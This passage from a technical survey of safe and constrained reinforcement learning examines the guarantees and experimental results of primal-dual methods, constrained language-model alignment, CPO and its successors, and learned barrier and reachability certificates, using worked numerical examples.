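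The next step turns this into a difference in reward, but the proof of the bound seems to leave out a division by 1−γ. The paper states earlier that reward is the sum of r × ρ divided by 1−γ. Restoring the division gives ε/(1−γ)². A companion paper by Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, has the same factor in its theorem and the same omission in its proof.

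A small example shows that the missing factor matters. A robot earns 1 per step until it falls down a staircase, and the ideal policy never falls, so its value at γ = 0.99 is 100. Suppose the network cannot reduce the probability of stepping off the edge below 0.5% at any step. Its best policy then differs from the ideal one by ε = 0.01, with 0.005 from the fatal action and 0.005 from the safe one. This policy has a 39% chance of falling within 100 steps, and its value is about 67. If no cost limit is binding, the price is zero and the printed bound limits the loss to 1. The actual loss is about 33, which is within the corrected bound of 100.

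The printed factor is correct if returns are multiplied by 1−γ, so that they lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, an error of ε = 0.01 in the action probabilities then permits a loss of ε/(1−γ) = 1, which is again the whole range. The bound is therefore vacuous under either convention, even before adding the price term. Keeping the permitted loss to 1% of the range would require ε = 0.0001. Paternain and colleagues say there is "almost no price to pay" for using a parametrized policy, but this is true only when ε is far smaller than 1−γ.

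The theorem also bounds only the dual value. A second theorem in the same paper shows that the price-adjustment loop brings the dual function close to P*, assuming that the learning algorithm gets within a fixed distance of the best score at every price. Neither theorem bounds the cost of the trained policy. As the robot with p = 1 shows, this cost can be twice the limit even when the dual value is exactly right.

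### Coarse tables and Gaussian policies

Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of a limited class of policies in a small gridworld. An agent had to cross from left to right over one of two bridges. The shortest path used the unsafe bridge, which the agent had to avoid with 99% probability. When the policy was a full table and an exact shortest-path algorithm maximized the score for each penalty on violations, the duality gap effectively vanished. When a single gradient step replaced the exact maximization, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge.

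They then forced groups of neighboring cells to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew as the groups got larger, which is the direction the theorem predicts, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn to reach the goal. A grid this small allows exact comparison with the ideal solution, which is rarely possible in problems where engineers need a network.

They also concede that most policies in the literature are not universal approximators of distributions, because the network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. A larger network can compute the mean more accurately, but the policy's distribution is still a bell curve in every state. For example, a vehicle facing an obstacle might do best to swerve left or right with equal probability, but a bell curve centered between the two makes driving straight into the obstacle the most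 likely action.

The companion paper uses such a policy in its experiment. It also gives a stronger safety guarantee, that the agent stays inside a safe set for T steps with probability at least 1−δ. This holds if the expected discounted number of steps outside the set is at most γᵀδ. Each step outside before time T adds at least γᵀ to that number, so the probabilities of being outside at each of those steps add up to at most δ.

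For 100 steps, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the allowance is about 0.018 discounted steps out of 100. The theorem assumes that the parametrized class contains a safe enough policy. If we derive that assumption from ε-universality, the corrected bound requires an ε of about two millionths, even when the ideal policy never leaves the safe set.

In the experiment, an agent steered around five obstacles with a required safety level of 0.999 for each. Its actions followed a Gaussian with a fixed spread, so it could not closely approximate a policy that always takes one exact action. The mean safety level over 500 evaluations met all five requirements after about 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations, and the final policy was safer than required. The learned penalty weights ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. Training with the lowest weight for every obstacle produced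 a policy that fell short of the required safety, while training with the highest produced a safe policy that earned less reward.

The primal-dual method set the penalties for violations well here, but the theorem does not cover the policy class used. The evidence that the agent was safe therefore comes from the evaluations.

### Language models and the closed-form optimum

Developers can put the same kind of limit on a language model. In *constrained alignment*, one learned model scores each response y to a prompt x for helpfulness, r(x, y), and another scores it for safety, g(x, y). Training maximizes

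E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

on the condition that the average safety score exceeds that of the reference policy π_ref by at least b. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from the trained model, and β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference.

This problem has a single decision, so the proof can use distributions over responses directly instead of occupancy measures. A mixture of two such distributions is also a distribution over responses, the expected scores are linear in the distribution, and the KL term is convex. By convex duality, the duality gap is therefore zero if some policy exceeds the required safety gain.

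The best policy at each price also has an explicit formula. Writing h for the safety score minus the level it has to reach,

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r + λh)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, suppose that the reference model gives a harmful answer and a safe answer with probability 1/2 each. The harmful one has r = 1 and g = 0, the safe one has r = 0 and g = 1, and β is 0.1. To raise the average safety score from 0.5 to 0.8, the odds of the safe answer have to be 4 to 1. This requires (λ−1)/0.1 = ln 4, so the price is about 1.14. At a price of 1.04, the safe answer would have a probability of only 0.60, so a small error in the price can matter a lot when β is small.

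Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this formula to avoid repeated training. Substituting it into the score gives the dual function in closed form, as β times the average over prompts of

ln E[exp((r + λh)/β)],

where the expectation is over responses from the reference model. The developers can therefore sample responses once, score them, and find the best price on a computer before training anything. They then train the language model once, with r + λg as its reward. For the training step, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the model to pairs of better and worse responses.

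The price is correct for the ideal distribution π_λ. For the trained model to approximate that distribution, Huang and colleagues require a large enough training set and a network that can represent every policy.

Their main experiment compares the ideal and the fitted object. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Alpaca-7B and calculated the safety gain that the ideal distribution would have at each price. They then trained the model at eight of these prices, for required gains between −1.4 and 5.4, and measured its gains. The predictions were close to the measurements, and the trained models nearly met the required gains. This agreement is better evidence for the method than the covering condition, which no network meets exactly.

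### A linear gap and a square-root constraint error

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, replace the covering condition with a number. Their *parametrization gap* ν is the largest error that remains when a network imitates an arbitrary policy as well as it can. It bounds two differences on every prompt: the total difference in response probabilities, and the difference in KL divergence from the reference. If all scores lie between −M and M, the duality gap for the network is at most

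(M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν,

with the price λ again taken from a slightly stricter problem. Unlike Paternain and colleagues, they also bound the constraint error, meaning the difference between the trained model's average safety score and that of the ideal solution. For one-shot training this error is at most

√(2 L (M + β + M‖λ‖₁) ν),

where L is the largest curvature of the dual function and λ is the ideal price.

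Suppose M = 1, β = 0.1, the prices are 1 and ν = 0.01. The variance of a score between −1 and 1 is at most 1, so the curvature can be as high as 1/β, or 10. The bound on the duality gap is then 2.1 × 0.01 = 0.021, about 1% of the range of the scores. The bound on the constraint error is √0.42 = 0.65, about a third of the range. Reducing ν a hundredfold, to 0.0001, would reduce the constraint bound only tenfold, to 0.065.

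The square root arises because a policy can score almost as well as the optimum and still be some distance from it. At a fixed price on violations, a model scores below the ideal distribution by exactly β times its KL divergence from it. A loss of 0.021 at β = 0.1 therefore allows a divergence of 0.21. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences in probability sum to at most the square root of twice the divergence, which again gives 0.65.

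The model in the class closest to the ideal distribution has a constraint error of at most Mν = 0.01. But training selects for the highest score, and a model farther from the ideal may score slightly higher. A developer who infers from a small duality gap that the safety limit nearly holds could be wrong by a factor of about 30 in this example.

These bounds have no factor of 1/(1−γ), but response length has a similar effect. A model writes its response one token at a time, and the differences at each token can add up. If they do, keeping the total difference below 0.01 over a 500-token response would require a difference of at most about 0.00002 per token.

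### One-shot and iterative training compared

Zhang and colleagues also propose an iterative method. After each round of training, they sample responses from the current model, measure its safety gain, and adjust the price before training again. The one-shot method instead uses a price that is right for a distribution the network may not reach.

The experiments compared the two methods on Alpaca-7B with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set of human judgments of how helpful and safe responses are. The required safety gain ranged from 3 to 9 points on the safety model's scale. Both methods trained for the same number of passes through the data, and the iterative method started from the Lagrange multiplier found by the one-shot method. Before each update to the multiplier, the iterative method sampled 64 responses to each of 600 prompts.

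One-shot training tended to fall short of the required gain at low thresholds and overshoot it at high ones. Iterative training stayed closer to the requirement at every threshold and produced more helpful responses for the same level of safety. At a threshold of 5, it also produced fewer responses with safety scores below −20, although the requirement applies only to the average score.

In a second experiment, they trained a LLaMA2-7B model to be helpful while requiring separate minimum gains in harmlessness and humor. The model generally met both requirements across 14 combinations of minimums. When both minimums rose from 0.2 to 1, the gain in helpfulness fell from 1.11 points to −0.02.

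The theory does not explain why the iterative method did better. The iterative method's bound on the constraint error allows for both a wrong price and an imperfect network, so for the same price it is at least twice the one-shot bound. In the numerical example it would be at least 1.3. If the dual function's curvature at the best price were a tenth of its maximum, the bound would be 3.0, which exceeds the full range of the scores. The experiment also does not show how much of the one-shot error comes from the network's limited capacity. Training for a few passes on a finite set of sampled pairs would leave errors even in a network that could represent the ideal distribution.

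The safety scores in the first comparison come from the same model used to set the prices and label the training pairs. The results show how well each method controls that model's score, but they would not reveal mistakes in the score. Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo compare responses from their one-shot models with those of the original model, and found a similar trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

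### Can a network nearly represent every policy?

All of these bounds depend on ε or ν being small. Paternain and colleagues argue that neural networks are universal approximators, so a larger network can make ε arbitrarily small. Zhang and colleagues call a small ν reasonable because very large language models are also universal approximators and developers keep aligned models close to the reference model.

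Universal approximation means that for each target function and level of accuracy, some network is large enough to approximate the target that accurately, but the size needed can depend on the target. The bounds require a single architecture of fixed size that can closely approximate *every* policy.

A counting argument shows that this is impossible for a model the size of Alpaca-7B. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each have at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. For N prompts, there are 2ᴺ policies that answer every prompt with a definite yes or no. Any two of these policies give opposite answers to some prompt, where they differ by 2, so no setting of the weights can be less than 1 away from both. If there are more than 112 billion prompts, some of these policies must be at least 1 away from everything the network can represent. A vocabulary of 1,000 words already gives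 10³⁰ ten-word prompts. With ν = 1 in the earlier example, the bound on the duality gap is 2.1, which exceeds the full range of the scores.

One could restrict the assumption to the prompts in a training set, which a large network might be able to memorize, but the guarantee would then apply only to those prompts.

The proofs by Zhang and colleagues apply the assumption only to the closed-form optima π_λ, which are reweighted versions of the reference model, so an aligned model does not need to reproduce an arbitrary list of yeses and noes. If the network can represent the relevant optimum with every response's probability within 1% of its ideal value, the loss in score is proportional to the square of that error. With scores between −1 and 1, the constraint error is then at most about 0.014, far below the 0.65 from the general bound. A weaker assumption about which policies the network must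 imitate, combined with a stricter measure of how well it imitates them, would therefore give a much more useful guarantee.

Whether real networks meet this condition is an empirical question. To reproduce π_λ token by token, a network has to increase the probability of each next token according to how well the responses that continue from it tend to score. More exactly, it has to compute the average of exp((r + λh)/β) over all the ways the reference model might continue. This average is a kind of value function, and learning it raises the approximation problems of the previous section. Learning it may be easy when an insult in the first sentence determines the safety score, but hard when the score depends on whether a long piece of code would work as malware.

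Closeness to the reference model is of limited help in approximating the target. The network can represent the reference exactly, so a target that barely differs from it is also easy to approximate. But Pinsker's inequality guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 only if the KL divergence is below 0.00005, which would mean that alignment had hardly changed the model. Training must also find a good approximation, and the sample-size result of Berner and colleagues shows that this can be infeasible when the error has to be small everywhere.

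### Preference data and the last policy

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) starts from the same problem over all distributions but focuses on limited data. Earlier methods of this type usually train a reward model, a cost model and the final language model, whereas this one trains only two models. It first applies DPO to helpfulness comparisons, then trains a second model on safety comparisons while adjusting the price on violations.

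They can omit the reward and cost models because the closed-form optimum also works in reverse. If a model is exactly optimal for some reward, then β log(π/π_ref) equals that reward up to a constant for each prompt. The first model therefore supplies the reward differences. The second training objective uses the same identity to express the cost of a response as

c = (r − β log(π/π_ref) − β log Z)/λ.

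The identity is exact only for the ideal optimum. If the first network deviates from that optimum, its error is divided by λ in the implied cost, so a λ of 0.1 makes the error ten times as large.

Du, Kong and Srikant prove bounds on both the lost reward and the constraint violation. The bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the possible responses, but a version of the method that collects new data during training removes this dependence. Du and colleagues describe Zhang and colleagues' work as mainly about the gap due to parametrization, and say the two sets of results cannot be compared directly because their assumptions and focus differ. The two analyses cover different sources of error, and adding their bounds would not give a valid combined guarantee without a new proof.

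Another difficulty with primal-dual training is that developers keep the last policy, which can behave differently from the average over training. In the robot example, a price slightly below 0.8 makes the crowded route best. Near-collisions then exceed the limit, the price rises above 0.8, and the robot switches to the empty route until the price falls again. The average over many rounds approaches 80 parcels and 25 near-collisions, but the last policy takes only one route. For a language model, using the average would mean storing every version and choosing one at random for each prompt. Averaging the versions' weights would produce a different model.

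*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows that the KL penalty does not remove this problem. Even when the ideal solution is unique, standard primal-dual updates may keep circling it, and in general only their average is guaranteed to converge. The paper's optimistic method damps the circling by correcting each update with a prediction of the next gradient. With this method, the last policy converges to the ideal solution if the policy can be any distribution, but not if it is limited to a network that cannot represent that solution.

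## Safe policy updates and the approximations that implement them

Primal-dual training lets the cost drift above its limit while the Lagrange multiplier adjusts, and at best it guarantees a safe policy only at the end. A robot learning in a working warehouse also needs to avoid crashes during training. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep every policy during training within the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from a policy that meets the limit and changes it in small steps. Before each step, it has to predict the new policy's cost using only data from the old one.

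### Predicting the cost of the next policy

The *advantage* of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much more the action is expected to cost than the policy's usual behavior in that state. The difference in cost between a new policy π′ and an old policy π is exactly

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1−γ),

where A_C is the old policy's cost advantage, and the states and actions are those of the new policy. The old data do not show which states the new policy will visit, so CPO substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The result is called the *surrogate* cost change.

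Suppose the warehouse robot turns left with probability 1/2 at each of its two junctions. It takes the crowded route, with 50 near-collisions, in a quarter of its runs, so it averages 12.5 near-collisions per run. An update raises the probability to 0.75 at both junctions. The surrogate predicts an increase of 6.25 from each turn, for a total of 25, exactly the limit. The actual average is 0.75² × 50, or about 28. The surrogate is too low because it calculates the second turn's effect as if the robot still made the first left turn half the time.

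Achiam and colleagues bound this error in three steps:

- The error is at most ε/(1−γ) times the total difference between the two policies' state distributions. Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.
- A change in behavior at one step affects the states at all later steps. The difference in state distributions is therefore at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation, which is half the summed difference in action probabilities.
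- By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

Together these give

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + surrogate change + √2 γε√D / (1−γ)².

Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest divergence in any state. An average is much easier to estimate from samples, but ε is still a maximum over all states.

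### The guaranteed step and the step CPO takes

One could choose each new policy so that the whole right-hand side stays at or below the limit d, and subtract a similar penalty from the surrogate reward. Every policy would then meet the limit, and the reward would never fall. Such a step always exists, because leaving the policy unchanged incurs no penalty.

However, the steps are too small to be useful. At γ = 0.99, the last term is about 14,000 ε√D. If the current cost is 20, the limit is 25 and ε is 0.1, D can be at most about 0.000013, even when the surrogate predicts no increase in cost. Achiam and colleagues allowed a divergence of 0.01 in their experiments, nearly 800 times as much.

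CPO therefore drops the last term. It maximizes the surrogate reward on two conditions: the predicted cost must be at most d, and D must be at most a fixed δ. The set of policies that meet the second condition is the *trust region*. Putting δ into the bound shows how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1−γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted violation is about 1,400ε. The experiments used cost limits between 0.1 and 10 and γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted violation to about 5,600ε.

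If each step costs at most 1, no policy can cost more than 100 at γ = 0.99, so with a limit of 25 the bound is vacuous once ε exceeds 0.054. In the junction example ε is 12.5, and the bound allows a violation of 17,500, while the actual violation is 3. The trust region would not have blocked the step either. The divergence is 0.13 at each junction, but junctions take up only about 2 of the robot's 100 effective steps. If the policy stays the same elsewhere, the average divergence is 0.0026, well below the trust region's threshold of 0.01.

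### What the code replaces

Even the trust-region problem is impractical to solve exactly for a neural network, so CPO treats the surrogate reward and cost as linear in the network's weights and the divergence as quadratic. The simplified problem has a known solution, but computing it requires inverting a matrix with one row per weight. The code therefore approximates it with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only matrix-vector products. A line search then shrinks the step until sample estimates satisfy the limits on both cost and divergence. If no step in the trust region can bring the predicted cost under its limit, a recovery step ignores reward and only reduces cost.

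| Idealized object | What CPO uses | Does the violation bound allow for it? |
|---|---|---|
| States the new policy visits | States the old policy visited | Yes, through the term with ε |
| Every possible policy | Policies the network can represent | Yes |
| Exact solution of the update | Linearization, quadratic form and conjugate gradient | Yes, if the new policy still meets both conditions |
| True predicted cost and divergence | Estimates from a batch of runs | No |
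| Exact cost advantages | Estimates from a learned critic | No |
| A step that meets the cost condition | A recovery step | No |

The second row shows a strength of CPO's bound, which holds for any set of policies that contains the current one, because it only compares two policies that the network can already represent and does not involve the best policy. Paternain and colleagues' bound on the duality gap, by contrast, needs a network that can nearly represent every policy.

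The third row holds because the proof uses only the two conditions, regardless of how the algorithm found the new policy. A line search that checked both conditions exactly would restore the bound even after a very poor linearization.

But the line search checks estimates from the same batch of runs that set the step's direction, so it can miss a cost that the batch understates. The critic adds another error. The general theorem behind the bound allows any function in place of the true value function, if ε is replaced by that function's largest expected one-step error under the new policy. But nobody can measure this error in every state, and CPO's advantage estimates also combine errors over many steps.

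These details affected safety in CPO's own experiments, in which simulated robots ran in circles within a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. In the harder environments, one setting of the advantage estimator greatly overestimated the size of the cost gradient, which led the algorithm to take unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues fixed this by changing the setting. In most environments they also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. CPO kept the true cost near or below its limit with this margin, and came fairly close to meeting the limit without it. A primal-dual method sometimes far exceeded the limit during training.

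### Measured trust regions and value estimates

CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which has the same divergence limit but no cost limit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a later refinement, instead removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues trained policies with both methods on simulated walking robots and measured how far each update moved the policy.

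TRPO kept the average divergence within its limit on both training and new data, which is fairly encouraging for CPO, whose bound depends on that average. But TRPO also exceeded PPO's ratio limit, so a small average divergence did not prevent large changes in the probabilities of individual actions. PPO itself repeatedly exceeded the ratio limit. Its clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, because all the ratios start at 1, so the optimizer's settings largely determine how far the policy moves. PPO without clipping scored 831 on a humanoid robot task, compared with 806 for standard PPO.

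Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) found in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* that the value network fitted its training targets closely, but its estimates differed from the true values by about 50% on a walking task. As in temporal-difference learning, the targets partly come from the network's own earlier estimates.

Ilyas and colleagues also compared gradient estimates from the usual 2,000 or so state-action pairs with an estimate from ten million. The correlation was often poor and sometimes zero or negative. Late in training, steps that raised the surrogate reward often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, which suggests that its mismatch came mainly from sampling error. These experiments measured rewards rather than costs. CPO used 50,000 to 100,000 steps per update, so its estimates were probably less noisy,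 although rare violations provide less information than frequent rewards.

*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that accurate value estimates matter more for performance than enforcing a trust region, and that true values often grow much faster during training than the critic's predictions. A cost critic that lagged in the same way would underestimate the cost while it was rising.

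### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) tested CPO on Safety Gym, a harder set of tasks. Three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards, at two levels of difficulty, which made 18 environments. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. Each method ran with three random seeds per environment.

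Violation here is the excess over the limit, divided by the same excess for PPO trained without a limit. CPO's average violation was 0.593, compared with 0.018 for a Lagrangian version of TRPO and 0.026 for a Lagrangian version of PPO. CPO also earned more reward, reaching 0.784 of the unconstrained level, compared with 0.331 for Lagrangian TRPO and 0.24 for Lagrangian PPO. On the four-legged robot, CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO with no limit.

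Ray and colleagues attributed the result to approximation errors in CPO and noted that it contradicted the earlier paper, of which Achiam was also the lead author. They tested CPO without one of its original safeguards, the safety margin based on predicted failures. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and limited the undiscounted cost of an episode, whereas CPO's bound applies to discounted cost.

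In this case the Lagrangian methods were safer than CPO, even though their guarantee during training is weaker. Approximation error alone cannot explain the difference, because the Lagrangian methods also rely on learned critics and sampled gradients. A plausible explanation is that a Lagrangian method keeps raising its penalty weight while the constraint is violated, which can compensate for a persistent error in the gradient. CPO computes a new weight from local estimates at every update, so it can repeat the same error each time.

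Sampling error was probably substantial too. For two of the robots, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 30, their average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 5.5, more than a fifth of the limit.

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) avoid CPO's linearization in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They first compute the best allowed distribution over actions in each sampled state, using a closed formula much like the one for constrained language models, and then fit the network to these distributions by supervised learning. The formula treats the learned cost estimates as exact. In theory, the method also replaces CPO's linearization error with a projection error, because the network may not be able to match the formula's output. In their experiments, it met the limits better than the baselines.

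### Reshaping the trust region

CPO's cost condition has no effect until a step would cross the limit, so one update can use up the entire margin. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) builds the limit into the trust region. Its method, C-TRPO, adds a barrier term to the divergence. This term grows as the policy approaches the cost limit and is infinite beyond it, so the trust region contains only safe policies.

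With a logarithmic barrier of weight 1 and δ = 0.01, an update can use at most about 13% of the remaining margin. If a robot has a cost of 20 and a limit of 25, one update could raise its predicted cost to about 20.7, and the next update would be smaller.

If the current policy is safe, the exact update would never violate the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues say that this update cannot be computed, because it requires the expected cost of a policy that has not yet run. C-TRPO uses the surrogate cost change instead, and its worst-case violation has the same form as CPO's, with a smaller effective δ. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy stays safe and converges to the best safe policy. This proof assumes that the model can represent every policy, a capacity condition that CPO's bound does not need.

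Estimation errors can still push the policy over the cost limit, so C-TRPO also has a recovery step. After a violation, it reduces only the cost until the estimated cost falls to 80% of the limit, which stops the policy from hovering at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. At the end of training, C-TRPO met the cost limit and CPO did not. C-TRPO also earned competitive rewards and accumulated fewer violations during training than the other high-reward methods. Separate tests showed that both the barrier and the 80% rule helped. They add that performance depends closely on accurate cost estimates, so C-TRPO still relies on the critic that produces them.

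### SB-TRPO and the zero-cost limit

For a robot that must never hit anyone, the natural limit on expected cost is zero. Costs cannot be negative, so meeting this limit means that violations have probability zero. CPO can perform badly under this limit even when every update is exact. The 2026 revision of *SB-TRPO* gives the example of an agent that can enter a second state, where one action earns a reward and the other risks a cost. As long as the agent might take the costly action, entering raises the expected cost, so CPO never makes entering more likely. An agent that initially enters 10% of the time can end up with at most 10% of the best reward.

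SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. Setting β = 1 gives CPO, including its recovery step. The main experiments use β = 0.75.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the idealized update converges to the lowest possible cost, which is zero if a perfectly safe policy exists. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best reward among the lowest-cost policies. The cost can never rise, so it must settle at some level. If that level were above the minimum, mixing the current policy with a safer one would give a lower-cost policy inside the trust region. Updates that achieved even a fixed fraction of that reduction would eventually take the cost below that level, which is a contradiction.

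This proof requires exact costs and the same mixtures of policies as the zero-duality-gap theorem, so it does not apply to a network that cannot represent those mixtures.

The version that runs on a network combines two gradient steps, one that increases reward and one that reduces cost. Its theorem is only local: if the cost gradient is not zero, a small enough step along the combined direction lowers the cost. The reward does not fall if the cost-reducing direction does not conflict with the reward gradient. The theorem assumes exact gradients and does not specify how small the step must be. It also does not rule out training stopping at an unsafe policy where the cost gradient is zero.

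The experiments covered seven Safety Gymnasium tasks with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. All competing methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the percentage of episodes without a violation, followed by the average reward with violating episodes counted as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 97%, 0.54 | 81%, 11 |
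| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 83%, −1.4 | 78%, −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 88%, −1.2 | 89%, −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 88%, −2.2 | 79%, 0.09 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 89%, −1.9 | 75%, 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 100%, 4.2 | 60%, 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 97%, −18 | 33%, 1.3 |

SB-TRPO generally balances safety and reward best, but about a third of its episodes on the two Goal tasks include a violation. CPO and C-TRPO are safer on those tasks but make almost no progress on them. Most of their updates were perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it, which suggests that they spent much of training recovering from constraint violations.

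The choice of limit accounts for part of the difference. With a limit of 15, C-TRPO reached a safe reward of 1.2 on Point Goal and completed 66% of episodes without violations, close to SB-TRPO's result. On Swimmer Velocity, fewer than 1% of C-TRPO's episodes were free of violations at the same limit.

The main version of SB-TRPO has no critic and uses the observed returns directly. On Car Goal, adding a critic at the same β lowered the share of safe episodes from 66% to 40% and raised the safe reward from 1.4 to 5.9. Raising β to 0.8 brought the safe share back to 62%, with a safe reward of 2.3. Removing the critic therefore did not clearly improve the trade-off, and critic error is unlikely to be the main reason for the remaining violations.

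### What line search and recovery can fix

Defenders of these methods usually argue that the approximations are mild and that a line search catches the bad steps. *SB-TRPO* supports this with histograms of approximation error, which compare the changes that the linear and quadratic formulas predicted with the actual changes in the surrogates and the divergence after the step. The formulas predicted the cost reduction accurately, underestimated the gain in reward and overestimated the divergence, so the steps were somewhat more cautious than necessary.

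The histograms are good evidence that the linear and quadratic approximations do little harm. But both sides of the comparison use the same samples, so it cannot detect sampling error or the difference between the surrogate and the true cost. The line search cannot detect these errors either. In SB-TRPO, it also checks only that the estimated cost does not rise, not that it falls by the required fraction.

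The idealized update can never increase the cost, but in the training curves for Car Circle, some policies that had reached nearly zero cost became unsafe again before recovering. *SB-TRPO* attributes such increases to limited samples, the quadratic approximation and sparse costs. On the Goal tasks, for example, the robot receives a cost only when it touches something it should avoid, so it receives zero cost whether it passes close to the object or stays far away.

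C-TRPO's results show that recovery steps help bring the cost back down. However, these steps start only after the estimated cost has crossed the limit, when CPO's guarantee about every policy during training may already have failed. For a deployed system, *SB-TRPO* recommends adding separate safeguards that operate while the policy runs.

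## Learned barrier and reachability functions as safety certificates

A safeguard that overrides a robot's actions must determine, in every state, whether the robot can still avoid danger and which action avoids it. Control engineers get both answers from a single function of the state. The function serves as a *certificate* because the robot stays safe if the function meets certain conditions in every state. For systems with more than a few state variables, this function is now often a trained network, which may meet the conditions in most states but not all.

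### The exact safety value function

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight toward a wall. Its state is its distance x from the wall in meters and its speed v toward the wall in meters per second. It can brake or accelerate at up to 1 m/s². The *safety margin* g measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once the robot has failed. Here, g is x.

The *Hamilton–Jacobi safety value function* V gives the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if it drives as well as possible from now on:

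V(s) = max over ways of driving of the minimum over time of g.

Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 meters, so V = x − v²/2 when the robot is moving toward the wall. At 3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, V is 1, because the robot can stop with a meter to spare. At 1 m and the same speed, V is −1.

The robot can avoid the wall from exactly the states where V ≥ 0, because from those states some way of driving keeps the margin from ever going negative. When disturbances such as wind affect the motion, V is the smallest margin that the robot can guarantee against the worst of them.

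The gradient of V determines which action is safe. If f(s, u) describes how the state moves under action u, then V changes at the rate ∇V·f(s, u). With u as the braking force, this rate is −v + uv. Full braking makes it zero, so the robot keeps its margin, while coasting makes V fall by v every second. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there if it always takes the action that maximizes this rate.

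For a task that ends at time T, V also depends on the current time t and solves the equation

∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V = g at time T,

where H is the highest rate ∇V·f that the robot can guarantee. Traditional methods solve this equation on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, a grid has 10,000 points for two state variables and a trillion for six. Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, puts the practical limit at about five dimensions.

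### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* B is a certificate with weaker requirements. It must be negative in every failed state, and in every state where B ≥ 0, some allowed action must satisfy

∇B·f(s, u) + α(B(s)) ≥ 0,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. With α(B) = B, for example, B can fall no faster than its current value per second. The quantity B·eᵗ then never decreases, so a robot that starts with B ≥ 0 keeps B ≥ 0 forever and never fails.

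The braking robot's safety value function meets these conditions, and so does B = x − v² (with B = x when the robot is moving away). Full braking makes B increase at the rate v. B requires 9 m of clearance at 3 m/s, twice what the robot needs, so its safe set is valid but smaller than necessary.

This freedom is useful for learned functions. The theorem applies to any function that satisfies the inequalities, so a network that serves as a barrier function does not have to match a particular function, as a network that approximates V does. If someone can verify that the inequalities hold in every state, the theorem applies to the trained network itself.

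### How a small residual can hide unsafe states

DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a network V̂ to satisfy the equation for V. At randomly sampled states and times, it measures the *residual*, which is how far the left side of the equation is from zero, along with the error at time T. Training reduces the average of these errors. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network with zero loss everywhere in the region would be the exact solution, but a trained network can have areas with much higher loss than the samples show.

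The braking robot shows that a function with a small average residual can still be badly wrong at some states. Suppose the states cover distances up to 10 m and speeds up to 4 m/s, with enough time left for the robot to stop. Adding a cone of height 1.5 and radius 0.1 to the exact V, centered on the state x = 1, v = 2, raises the value there from −1 to 0.5, so the altered function labels a certain crash as safe. The residual inside the cone can reach about 32 because the cone's sides are steep. But the cone covers less than a thousandth of all states, so the average residual stays below 0.03.

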